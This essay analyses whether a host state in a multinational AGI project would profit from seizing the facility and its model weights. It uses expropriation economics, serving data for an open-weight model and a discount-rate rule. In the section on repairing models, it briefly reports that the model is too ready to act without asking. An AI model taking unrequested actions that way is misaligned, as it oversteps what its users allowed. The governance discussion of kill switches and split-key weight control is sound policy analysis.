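# Copyable model weights and the payoff from seizing a joint AI facility

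## The joint project, the host state and the argument about seizure

Several governments could build frontier AI, meaning AI at the level of the most capable models of the day, in a joint project where they share the costs and the decisions. The member with the computers on its territory, the host state, would control the roads, power lines and police around the facility. Because the other members, its partners, would lack this control, the host could carry out a seizure by breaking the agreement and taking sole control of the facility and everything in it.

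In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation, designs a joint project with this danger in mind. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. His plan includes switches that let other members shut down the data centres in case the US defects, for example if it "takes full control of the data centres after creating AGI".

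No such project exists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, observed that no international organisation ran a frontier AGI effort and that, as far as the public knew, no national government did either. MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. According to a footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The proposal does include numbers, though, while most others of this kind stay very general.

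### What the proposal gives the host

MacAskill's plan has nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. The US would hold 52% of both the equity and the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The rest would go to later investors and to countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the US could pass them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy or release a model and what aims its developers may build into it, need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

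The template is Intelsat, the consortium that the US and its allies set up in 1964 to run a global satellite system. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but it needed some European votes for important decisions, and under the agreements of 1973 it accepted a cap of 40%. It is mildly encouraging that a dominant member kept a bargain that cost it votes, although Intelsat's satellites were in orbit, where no member could seize them with soldiers.

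The voting shares also affect how much the host would gain from seizure. A host with 52% of the votes already makes most decisions and collects about half the profit. Seizure would give it the other half and full control over the major decisions, but it would lose its partners' money, chips and staff. Measured this way, the gain is a good deal smaller than the whole value of AGI, unless the major decisions are the most important ones. They may well be, since under the draft treaty they include the rules meant to stop the AI from being loyal to any single country.

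MacAskill proposes several safeguards against seizure. Half of the computing capacity would be in the US and half on other founders' territory, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to the kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights (the files that hold a trained model) and give each founder a part, so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders to agree. The newsletter version suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method of splitting a key into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it but any fewer reveal nothing about it.

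MacAskill concedes that the US might not accept the kill switches. In a milder variant, which MacAskill credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. Bostrom, who would prefer a company with shareholders all over the world, describes a third arrangement, in which the data centres keep running only while at least N of M countries periodically send them a signed message. If N is low enough, no single country could halt the work, but a large enough group could.

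Spreading the sites across countries protects the chips better than it protects the model. If half the chips are abroad, the host can seize only the other half. But if there is an unlocked copy of the model on the host's soil, the host can seize the complete model, however many copies exist elsewhere. Copies abroad can still prevent the host from gaining a monopoly. Partners who hold their own copy would still have the model after a seizure, and Bostrom points out that they could, as a last resort, seize whatever is on their own territory.

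Cost, however, is a reason to use a single site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a separate US-led project, with allies and companies, to consolidate the largest training runs at one cluster. It projects that by 2030 such a run could occupy tens of millions of accelerators, the chips built for AI computation, and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants supply. The run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a good reason to share the expense. But using one giant site would also give the host state the most to seize.

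### The oil field and the obsolescing bargain

Foreign investors have long faced hosts with this kind of power. The economist Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) popularised the standard account, the "obsolescing bargain", in which bargaining power shifts to the host once the foreign investor has sunk money into the project.

Before an oil company drills abroad, it can walk away and try another country. The government cannot extract the oil alone, so it offers good terms. Vivoda's thesis chapter *Extant Literature and Hypotheses* (2008) recounts that Charles Kindleberger described this stage as a market with one buyer and one seller. The company would accept less than it gets, and the country would still gain if it conceded more, so the terms between those limits depend on their relative strength. Once the company has drilled, it cannot move the wells, so it can threaten to leave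 only by threatening to abandon its own investment. Theodore Moran called this the "hostage effect".

The host can now reopen the deal. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes options ranging from higher taxes to complete expropriation. Vivoda cites a finding that governments and companies renegotiate large infrastructure concessions after 2.1 years on average, although the contracts typically run for 15 to 30 years. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) applies the same reasoning to data centres and chip factories. Once the investor has sunk the capital, the government can raise a tax rate it had promised to keep low, renegotiate access to land or power, or in extreme cases take the assets.

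Something usually holds the host back, though. It may still need foreign engineers who know how to keep the wells producing, spare parts, and buyers for the oil. Vivoda lists technological know-how, managerial skill and access to markets among the things that give an oil company leverage. Eden and colleagues make the point more generally: a company that can keep supplying new technology keeps the host dependent, and then the bargain need not obsolesce. They report that many scholars had given up on Vernon's model by 2004, because in case after case the companies had protected their terms. Stephen Kobrin's 1987 study of manufacturers found little sign of the shift, particularly in high-technology sectors. (Eden and colleagues would keep the model as a special case of a wider theory of bargaining.)

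Judging by that record, a frontier AI facility should be fairly safe from seizure, because it is about as high-technology as a plant can be and depends on a steady supply of new ideas. The argument that the host state would be more tempted to seize it rests on the claim that AI is different, because the model weights already contain the foreigners' know-how.

### Training, weights and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of connected layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer runs enormous quantities of text, images or other data through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts.

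When training stops, the developer saves the weights as files. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also takes accelerators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent improvements have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computation at the time of use. So a host that took the files but had few accelerators would get less out of them than the partners had been getting.

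A joint facility consists of a site with its chips, a set of files, and people, and a seizure affects each differently. The site stays where it is, like an oil well, although its chips wear out and become obsolete. Anyone with access to the files can copy them in full without damaging the original. Foreign staff can go home, but the host's own nationals would probably stay, and how much of the project's knowledge they have depends on how the members divided the work.

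Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training code and data, which developers often keep back even when they publish the weights. A host that takes over the whole building may well find the code and data there along with the weights. It would then be in a better position than someone who has only downloaded a model, at least if it has people who can understand the code and data.

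### Theft and lawful orders

Seizing the facility differs from stealing the weights. A thief copies the weights in secret, perhaps without the owner ever noticing, and has to find chips elsewhere, while the joint project continues with its staff and chips. A host that seizes the facility acts openly and gets the hardware too, but ends the cooperation. MacAskill distinguishes the safeguards against each. The kill switches and split weights are meant to stop the host from defecting, while the project's general information security is meant to stop non-members from stealing the model.

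A host could secretly copy the weights first and seize the building later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers confining weights to the data centre where they were trained. This works only if the security also holds against insiders from the country that operates the data centre, and the paper rates its feasibility as medium, one to five years away.

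A government can also get much of what it wants from a company by lawful order. Bostrom lists the American tools, which are export rules, limits on foreign ownership and the Defense Production Act, under which the government can make firms disclose capabilities and give its orders priority. Investors may reasonably fear that such orders amount to expropriation. For the government, they have a great advantage over seizure because the company survives and its researchers keep working there. But a joint project belongs to several states under a treaty, and an order from one of them that overrode the others would already breach that treaty. If the order gave the host sole control, it would be a seizure.

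### The argument, step by step

The case that seizing an AI facility pays better than seizing an oil field goes like this.

1. The weights are a finished product. They fix what the model can do, and a copy does exactly what the original does. This is a question for engineers, who can list what a working service needs besides the files.

2. The weights work without the people who made them. Strangers already run open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and adapt them without the developer's help. Engineering evidence bears on this too, and so does the record of past expropriations. If foreign know-how never protected a plant, then its absence in AI changes little.

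3. So the prize comes at once. An oil ministry may spend years learning to run what it took, whereas the host of an AI facility would have a working model on the first day. That depends on whether the locks and kill switches hold, and on whether the host can run the site alone. Histories of actual takeovers help here, because they record how far output fell and for how long.

4. So the temptation is greater. This needs more than a quick prize. The host also has to compare what it takes with what it would have received by staying in, and with whatever its partners do to punish it. Bargaining theory deals with this comparison under the heading of self-enforcing agreements, which each side keeps because keeping them pays more than breaking them.

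One can accept the first three steps and still object that a seized model loses its advantage over time. Oil in a seized field is still oil ten years later, but a seized model falls behind as everyone else's improve. The host has taken a capability lead, the gap between its best model and what others can use. It keeps that lead only for an exclusive period, from the seizure until somebody else has a model as good. Measurements of how fast leads in AI have disappeared give an idea of how long that period might be. The host could extend it by continuing the research, but some of the researchers have gone home. Experiments on AI systems that carry out AI research can help show whether the seized model could do their work, and forecasts are needed for what the experiments don't cover.

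How much the ageing matters depends on what a host could do with a few months alone. MacAskill describes two outlooks among American leaders. In the first, they expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet. In the second, they take seriously an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement so much that algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. MacAskill uses the distinction to ask why the US would join a project, but it also applies to why a host would leave one. A leader with the first outlook has little reason to wreck an alliance for a model that will soon be ordinary, but to a leader who expects an intelligence explosion, a few months might look like enough to gain a permanent advantage. MacAskill thinks the first outlook, or something close to it, is more likely, but that a joint project is more likely to come about under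 the second.

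## Engineering evidence: what a host would hold on the first day

Companies already run large AI models that they had no part in training, and their experience is a fair test of how much a host could do with seized files. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient example because few public models are as large, and Moonshot, chip analysts and cloud companies have all published details of what it takes to run it. It trailed the best closed models when it came out, but its size matters more for this comparison.

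### The files

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, and a link carrying 10 gigabits per second would move them in about 37 minutes. Moonshot AI stores them more compactly, in a format called MXFP4 that uses about 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, according to its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026). Rounding numbers that coarsely can reduce accuracy, so Moonshot applied the rounding during the later stages of training to let the model adjust to it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page by a firm that tests AI chips, some parts keep a higher precision, including the attention layers, which relate each word to earlier ones. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded the whole model and measured 1,561 gigabytes, which would take about 21 minutes over the same link.

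A joint project might train a much bigger model than K3. In Forethought's proposal, MacAskill suggests training runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. The files wouldn't necessarily grow proportionally, but even if they were ten times the size of K3's, they would take only about three and a half hours to move. A host that takes over the building doesn't have to move them, because they are already in its territory. The transfer time matters more to the partners, who could update a copy abroad every night if the rules let them.

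Copying the weights also leaves the original intact, so any copies the partners have work exactly as before. The chips are more like an oil field. Every barrel the host sells from a seized field is one the former owner can't sell, and a chip running the host's work can't run the partners' work at the same time.

### Chips, software and power

K3 is made up mostly of 896 blocks known as experts, and it uses only 16 of them for each token (a word or a piece of one). The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives the number of parameters used for each token as 104 billion. This saves computation, but all 2.8 trillion parameters normally have to sit in the accelerators' memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running language models, the model barely fits into one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators and needs at least 16 of the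 slightly older B200. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more. Eight B300s are enough to run the model, but a large group with fast links between the chips runs it more efficiently.

The chips also have to be recent. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, Nvidia's GB300 system processed 11,814 tokens per second per chip while giving each user 107 tokens per second. The H200, from the previous generation, processed 70 tokens per second per chip. The chips in a seized facility are presumably suitable, since the project bought them to run its own models.

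A good deal of software sits between the chips and the user. A serving program spreads the weights over the chips and schedules requests. A tokenizer cuts text into the roughly 160,000 kinds of token that K3 can handle. Another program must arrange the user's text, the earlier conversation and any tool descriptions in exactly the right format, and another must separate the output into reasoning, answers and requests to use a tool. Longer jobs also need agent software, which carries out those requests and feeds back the results. Small mistakes in this software can badly degrade the model's output. Moonshot warns that output quality "may become highly unstable" if the agent software fails to pass back all of K3's earlier reasoning.

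Power would be a small obstacle to running a few copies. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that by December 2025 OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on more than 200 megawatts. At that rate of about 2 kilowatts per chip, a minimal installation of K3 on 16 chips would draw about 32 kilowatts. Running a whole site of that size would take more than 200 megawatts, but the host controls the grid connection.

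The site also needs technicians to maintain the cooling and network and repair broken servers, and many of them would probably be local. It needs engineers who understand the serving software too, but they are scarcer, and some might well be among the foreigners who leave.

### How outsiders fared with K3

On the day Moonshot published the weights, the vLLM team released software that ran them with no visible loss of quality. K3 on vLLM scored 93.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 81.8% on MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93.5% and 81.6%. Inferact, an outside company that works on vLLM, also made K3 faster by training a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead, so that K3 can check all the guesses in one pass. This raised single-user speed from 118 to 370 tokens per second without changing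 K3's weights.

Other companies soon sold access to K3 from their own data centres. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis counted 11 providers and checks their accuracy by giving each the same tests of tool use, hard exam questions and long documents. It reported that those with results scored between 93% and 102% of a reference service's score (scores above 100% are presumably noise). Databricks scored lowest and also accepted only about a fifth as much text at a time as most of the others. Speeds ranged from 48 to 424 tokens per second. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) records 32.9 tokens per second for Moonshot's own service at release, so K3's maker had no advantage in speed.

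These companies already had some familiarity with K3, though. In a preview five days before the weights came out, vLLM (2026) reported that selected partners, approved by Moonshot, had begun testing. Moonshot had also shared the design in advance and contributed code for one of the harder parts, which stores earlier work for reuse. Under Moonshot AI's licence, a company that sells access to K3 and has annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. That would cover a provider like Amazon, which was on Artificial Analysis' list by late October. A host that had just driven out its partners could not expect the kind of help Moonshot gave.

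A provider can have a model's weights and still run them incorrectly. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes complaints about odd test results after the company released K2 Thinking. Many came from wrong settings, such as the one that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. But Moonshot then found widespread differences between its own service and other providers', and it concluded that users couldn't tell a weak model from a badly installed one. The company argues that the knowledge needed to run open weights correctly must be open too. It now publishes a set of tests that providers can run on their own installations, which takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

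A host would start from a better position than these providers did, because the project's engineers would leave behind a working service with the right settings. It might hardly notice their absence until something had to change, such as the type of chip or the version of the serving software. So the claim that the host gets the prize at once looks about right for running the model, assuming no lock or switch prevents it. Without the foreign engineers, the facility would probably keep running, but with some loss of quality and speed, perhaps for weeks.

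### Adapting, repairing and replacing the model

Running a model is the easiest thing to do with it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, ask how independent in AI a country without its own leading developer can become. They think such a country could gain control over running and deploying models, but could not train frontier models at the leaders' pace or control the talent this requires. Adapting a model to new work and repairing its faults are harder than running it but easier than training a frontier model at that pace.

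The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on examples of the work it should do. The files supply the most expensive ingredient, a model with broad abilities, but not the examples or a way to grade the results. Fine-tuning all of the weights also takes considerably more memory than running them. The tools may also lag behind the release of the weights. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to high scores. When K3's weights came out, vLLM could generate the model's attempts for such training, but its developers still listed full support for the whole process as future work. An outsider relying on these tools could therefore run K3 on the first day but would have had to wait, or write more software, to train it this way.

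The host might want to retrain a seized model quite soon, perhaps to make it loyal to a single country, which MacAskill's draft treaty is meant to rule out. It would then have to find out whether the retraining had worked, including in situations nobody had thought to test. This is harder than keeping a service online, and the people who originally trained the model would be much better at it.

A host would have similar trouble repairing the model. K3 sometimes writes its requests to use a tool in a format that the software reading them doesn't expect, so the request gets lost. vLLM advises operators to retry or to restrict the output to valid formats. K3 is also too ready to act without asking, and Moonshot tells users to give it stricter instructions. Outsiders can apply all of these remedies, but they only work around the faults. To remove a fault from the model, someone has to work out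 what in the training caused it and then train the model differently. Moonshot blames K3's overeagerness on its training's emphasis on long and difficult tasks. That explanation comes from knowing how the training went, and it would be very hard to recover from 1.5 terabytes of weights. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the training data, and how Moonshot collected and labelled it, as undisclosed.

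The weights help least with training a successor. Moonshot reports that K3 uses computing power about 2.5 times more efficiently than its predecessor K2, and credits this to the new architecture together with better "training and data recipes". Much of the architecture is public, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by codepointer, explains that several pieces of the software are too. One of these runs the sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers in which K3 practised its tasks during reinforcement learning. Moonshot used 51 million of them. But sandboxes are useful for training only with worthwhile tasks and reliable ways to score them, and learning which tasks to choose probably takes many failed experiments.

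A host that takes the whole building may find the tasks and the records of past experiments there, as well as the code and data. What it would mainly lack is people who know why the records look as they do, and how many of them leave depends on who did the work. MacAskill would have the project hire one or more companies to develop the AI, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as his examples. If the US were the host and the developer were American, most of the researchers might already live there, although some would be foreign citizens and others might refuse to work for a project that their government had just seized. A smaller host that relied on an American contractor could lose nearly the whole team. (The model itself might fill some of the gap, as an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising low-level chip code late in its development.)

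### How many copies a seized site could run

Each running copy of a model occupies chips, so the number of chips at the site limits how much work the host can get out of the files. A host that seized a site like the one at Abilene, with 100,000 GB200 chips, could run 6,250 copies of K3 at the minimum of 16 chips per copy, or about 1,560 in the groups of 64 that Moonshot recommends.

However, one copy can serve many users at once. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 4,579 tokens per second for each GB200 chip when every user receives 50 tokens (roughly 35 to 40 words) per second. That total includes tokens the model reads, and an AI agent that writes code rereads the same long instructions and files at every step. Dividing the total by 50 therefore gives far too many users, about 90 per chip or 9 million for the site. If one token in 100 is new output, the site could keep about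 90,000 agents writing at 50 tokens per second. If one in 20 is new, it could keep about 460,000.

The host could probably run tens or hundreds of thousands of agents with a model of K3's size, and perhaps a tenth as many with a model ten times as large. That is an enormous workforce to acquire in a day, even if each agent is less reliable than a good employee. But not all of it would be a gain, because with 52% of the votes the host would already have had a large say in what the agents worked on.

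The chips are valuable whatever model runs on them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with chips of this generation earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. At that rate, a site of Abilene's size would earn close to $400 million a month if customers would still deal with the new owner.

This income wouldn't last without new investment. A faithful copy of the weights will do in ten years exactly what it does today, but data centre operators replace their chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. At that rate, a host with 100,000 chips would have to buy between 17,000 and 33,000 a year to maintain that number. The old chips may become uneconomic before they break. NVIDIA measured up to 30 times as much output per megawatt from its next system, Vera Rubin, as from the GB300, although this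 was for a different model at a single, demanding speed.

The host's bargaining position is weaker here than with an oil well. It supplies the land and the power, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that chips and servers lose about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs. The host would have to keep buying chips and servers, and some of the sellers would be the countries it had just cheated. MacAskill expects countries that matter to the chip supply, such as the Netherlands and Japan, to threaten to withhold chips or chipmaking equipment even while they are negotiating to join. A seizure would give them a much stronger reason to do so. This would matter little in the first month, but a host that planned to use the site for ten years would have to take it seriously.

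### Who else has a copy

The day after a seizure, the host has the same model as the day before, and its lead over countries outside the project is no larger. Seizure can change the partners' access to the model, depending on where the copies are.

If the only complete copy is on the host's soil, the partners lose the model when the host shuts them out. They must then use an older version, an open-weight model or whatever closed model a company will sell them. The host's capability lead over them is the gap between the seized model and the best of these substitutes. The argument about seizure seems to be meant for this case, and the engineering evidence mostly supports it.

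If the partners have working copies too, the host gets no such lead. K3 runs on 16 chips or fewer, so even a partner with a tiny share of the project's computing power could keep running it. The host might still be able to run many more copies, and it would no longer need anyone's consent for how it used them. Under MacAskill's plan, though, half of the chips would be abroad, so the partners together could run about as many copies as the host. The copies abroad would have to be recent, because a partner whose copy is six months old is six months behind on the day of the seizure. Every extra site with a usable copy is also another place for outsiders to steal it from, and MacAskill already counts the larger number of participants as a possible security weakness.

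In the remaining case, no single site has a usable copy. MacAskill's plan to encrypt the weights and split them among the founders is meant to achieve this, "if technically feasible". That condition is a serious one, because a model has to run somewhere to be useful, so the protection has to cover the machines that run it as well as the stored files. Moonshot wants fast links between K3's 64 chips, so dividing each running copy between countries would probably make it very slow. If the protection worked, the host would be left with a large data centre and any open-weight model it chose to load, which its partners could also download.

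## Bargaining theory: when a one-time prize outweighs staying in

A host that could run the seized model immediately might still do better by not seizing it, because seizure would end its share of everything the project made later. Economists have long studied this choice, mostly for oil wells, mines and factories. They start from the fact that no court can force a sovereign state to honour a contract on its own territory, so any agreement has to be self-enforcing.

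### How a repeated deal holds together

*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) describes a company that invests repeatedly in a host country. In each period the company decides how much to invest, and chance then determines how much the plant produces. The host then either takes the payment the contract allows or confiscates the whole output.

If there is only one period, the host confiscates, because its payment is only part of the output and it has nothing further to lose. The company foresees this and doesn't invest. Agreeing on ten periods leads to the same result. The host would confiscate in the tenth, so the company wouldn't invest then, which leaves the host no reason to hold back in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the company never invests.

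Without a known last period, the host has a future to protect. It keeps the contract as long as

t + αW ≥ y

where t is the payment it is due now, y is the output it could confiscate, and W is the value of everything it expects from the next period onwards. The discount factor α is a number below 1 that converts next period's money into today's. The condition has to hold after every outcome, including the best years, when y is largest.

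The simplest contract would keep both the host's share and the company's investment constant. If the host is patient enough, this works even at the efficient level of investment. If not, the company can invest less, so that there is less to take. But Thomas and Worrall found that the company can do better by paying the host late. The host would lose any future payment by confiscating the plant, so the company can safely invest more as the payment date approaches. In the company's best contract, investment never falls, and a host that doesn't mind risk receives nothing until investment has almost reached its maximum.

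In Thomas and Worrall's worked example, the plant produces either nothing or 4√I, with equal odds, where I is the investment, and the efficient investment is 1. With α at 7/8, their formulas give a starting investment of only about 0.26, which rises to 0.43, 0.70 and then 1 over three good periods. If α is below 2/3, investment never reaches 1. In the published version, Thomas and Worrall (1994) connect the result to Vernon's obsolescing bargain because the company's expected returns decline over time, although in their model the decline is planned from the start.

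Oil companies seem to behave roughly this way. In *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022) studied the oil majors' assets that began producing between 1974 and 1999. In countries with weak institutions, investment, production and tax payments all came two years later than in countries with strong ones. To show that the risk of expropriation caused the delay, they extended the data back to 1960, when the threat of military force from the majors' home countries still deterred host countries from expropriating.

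A joint AI project that followed Thomas and Worrall's advice would build its site in stages and let the host's rewards grow over time. Forethought's proposal, which would give the US 52% of equity and votes, looks more like the constant share that they improve on. A single giant cluster would fit their advice even less well.

Their basic model also assumes that the host can't operate the plant after the company leaves. They note that a host with its own, inferior technology would gain something extra by confiscating, which belongs on the right-hand side of the condition, next to y. For an AI facility, that extra gain could be most of the prize.

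### Know-how that leaves and know-how that stays

*Democracy and Expropriations* (Christensen, 2010) summarises a model from *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations from Perfect Capital Mobility* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1984) in which the investor brings something intangible, such as managerial skill, and can withdraw it if the host expropriates. Productivity then drops. The investor puts in capital only up to the point where this loss would still outweigh the host's gain, so no expropriation happens, but the country gets less investment than it could use.

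In this bargaining model, the host must decide whether to expropriate before the company commits its managers. Thomas and Worrall call that assumption "rather forced" for capital that is already in place. The timing is worse for the investor when the asset is a trained AI model, because the developers have already done most of the work needed to run it. If they leave, the host loses their help with the next model, so productivity still drops. But the drop comes months later, and the host can use the seized model until then.

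Investors can try to keep the host from controlling something essential. Christensen describes a 1999 model by Monika Schnitzer in which investors' control of an essential input protects the investment if that control is strong enough. MacAskill suggests splitting the decryption key among the founders, which is an attempt to make the weights such an input. Partners could also hold back their best people or methods, but that would make the project worse for everyone. Fioretti, Iaria and colleagues (2022), in *Sovereign Hold-Up and Technology Adoption*, found evidence of this loss in the North Sea. After Norway's Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that the state couldn't raise royalties retroactively, companies there adopted an advanced extraction method faster than companies in British waters.

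Opp (2008), in *Expropriation Risk and Technology*, measures a host's competence by ρ, the fraction of the company's profit that the host could earn by taking over the project and running it alone. In one of Opp's numerical examples, the host's income rises with ρ up to 0.51, because a more competent host can demand a larger payment for staying in. Above 0.51, the host is so tempted to seize the project that the company has to invest less, and the host's income falls. Above 0.59, the company doesn't invest at all. The published version, Opp (2012), therefore treats the company's technological edge as the source of its property rights.

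A file that contains the know-how seems to remove that edge, since ρ for running the AI model would be close to 1 on the first day. Opp considers a company choosing between a highly automated plant and a less productive one that needs skilled foreign workers. The company may prefer the second because the host would find it harder to run alone. A trained AI model is like an almost fully automated plant. But ρ stays constant in Opp's model, whereas the value of a seized AI model would fall as other developers caught up.

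*Multinational Firms, Technology Diffusion and Trade* (Ethier and Markusen, 1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1996) models knowledge that ages. A company develops a product that stays new for two periods. A local partner that makes it in the first period learns enough to make it alone in the second, and after that everyone knows how to make it. No law protects the knowledge. The company can export from home, which keeps the knowledge secret; license a partner to make this one product; or set up a subsidiary whose staff receive a share of the profits and the right to make all the company's future products.

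A subsidiary's staff stay loyal to the company because they want its next product. That prospect is worth less to them if they are impatient or if many companies are competing, because each of N equally capable companies has only a 1/N chance of developing the next product. As knowledge becomes more important relative to the fixed cost of producing abroad, the company moves from a simple licence to a subsidiary. Beyond a certain point, no share it is willing to pay the staff prevents them from defecting, and it settles for a series of one-period licences.

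Of the four theoretical models, this one is closest to the case of a seized file. The partners can't take back the current AI model, so they have to rely on the host wanting the next one. The promise of a next model is worth a great deal if the joint project is the only serious developer, but if it is one of five, the host might reasonably hope to buy something just as good elsewhere. The theoretical model also suggests an alternative for members that want only to use the AI. Sending text across a border costs very little, so the project could export the AI's answers instead of the file, though someone would still have to host the machines that produce them.

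### A rule for staying or seizing

The following rule is original and only an illustration. None of the four models contains it, but it applies their reasoning to a prize that is complete at first and then disappears. It uses five quantities:

- V is the yearly value to the host of having sole use of a frontier model, over and above what it could do with a model that anyone can download.
- s is the host's share of that value under the agreement, counting influence as well as money.
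- r is the host's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it marks down future gains.
- L is the exclusive period in years.
- C is the cost of whatever punishment follows, as a lump sum at the time of the seizure.

A host that stays in receives sV a year for ever, which is worth sV/r today. A host that seizes the model receives all of V, but only for L years, which is worth V(1 − e^(−rL))/r, and it pays C. Staying is at least as good if

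s ≥ 1 − e^(−rL) − rC/V

With no punishment at all, the host needs at least the following share to stay in:

| Exclusive period | r = 10% | r = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3% | 15% |
| 7 months | 5.7% | 25% |
| 2 years | 18% | 63% |
| 5 years | 39% | 92% |

How quickly other developers have caught up in the past can indicate which of these periods is realistic. The thresholds for a lead of a few months are low, at least for a patient host. Running the model perfectly for seven months and then having no advantage is worth about as much to it as getting 5.7% of the full benefit forever, which in Opp's terms is a permanent ρ of 0.057.

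Now suppose that the host seizes an oil field, runs it badly, and gets half its former value forever. The host stays in only if s is at least 50%, whatever its discount rate. At first the oil field yields only half of V, while a seized model yields all of it. But at a 10% discount rate, the oil field is worth five years of V, and the seven-month model is worth only about 0.57 years of V. A seized model would have to stay unmatched for almost seven years to be worth as much as the oil field.

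Some oil projects are more like the model. Rice University's *Shale oil investments may be protected from nationalization, experts say* reports an argument about shale investment in Argentina. Shale companies have to keep drilling new wells. If the government broke the contract and they stopped drilling, production would quickly collapse, and the government would get little output or income from what it had seized.

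Under this rule, the exclusive period a host needs to profit from seizure depends heavily on its share. With a share of 52%, the US would need more than seven years at a discount rate of 10%, or about a year and a half at 50%. If the other eight founders divided their 15% equally, each would have just under 2%, and at a discount rate of 10% such a host would need only ten weeks. If seizure would give that host a seven-month lead, its partners could deter it by threatening a punishment worth at least four and a half months of V. That may be easy against a small country that depends on its allies, but MacAskill's plan to put half the chips outside the US would still place some of them in the countries with the least to lose by leaving.

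All of this assumes that the host gets sole use of the model. If its partners have working copies, V is smaller.

### A lasting gain from a temporary lead

This reassuring arithmetic assumes that the host gets nothing from the seizure after L years. But a host might use the exclusive period to win something it keeps after others catch up, such as a military advantage or a research lead that keeps renewing itself. If the present value of that gain is D, the threshold rises by rD/V. With r at 10%, an exclusive period of seven months and D equal to five years of V, the threshold rises from 5.7% to 56%, so even a host with 52% would prefer to seize.

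A D of that size is equivalent to an income of half of V forever, so the host is in the same position as the country with the badly run oil field. The temptation can be very strong even when the exclusive period is very short, provided a few months are enough to win the lasting gain. That depends partly on whether the AI can speed up AI research.

Leaders would have to guess the size of D. If they think they have a one-in-five chance of winning a prize worth five years of V, the expected D is one year of V, and the threshold is about 16%. A leader who expects AI to resemble electricity would put D near zero, while one who expects an intelligence explosion might put it far above five years of V.

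An important objection is that the joint project might win the same lasting gain if the host stayed in, so by leaving, the host would also give up its share of that gain. If the project would win exactly as much, and the members would divide it in the same proportions as V, the threshold in the example falls from 56% to 37%. New medicines or better chip designs might fit this description, but power over the partners doesn't, because a host can't share it with them. D is therefore most dangerous when the host can't get an equivalent gain by staying in.

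One of Forethought's aims for the project is to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), because such control could lead to world dictatorship. Forethought also argues that being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable for safety. If a few months matter that much to a cautious project, they could matter just as much to a host that wanted to use them for another purpose.

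### When the assumptions fail

Governments' discount rates vary, and the person who decides on a seizure may not expect to be in office for long. Opp multiplies a government's discount factor by its chance of remaining in power, so a sudden fall in that chance can trigger an expropriation. A leader who would discount at 10% in a secure job, but expects to last another two and a half years on average, would act as if r were 50%. The threshold for a seven-month lead is then 25%.

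*The Politics of FDI Expropriation* (Azzimonti, 2018) likewise finds that more political turnover strengthens the incentive to expropriate while in power. Elections can also have the opposite effect, because voters may punish a leader who ruins a profitable relationship. In Christensen's model, which combines the two effects, more competition for office raises the risk of expropriation up to a point and then lowers it. Data on mineral industries in 27 developing countries largely supported the model. It is hard to say how far this applies to the US, and leaders often care about what they leave their party or country. Still, a discount rate of 10% is probably too low for a government that is fighting to stay in power.

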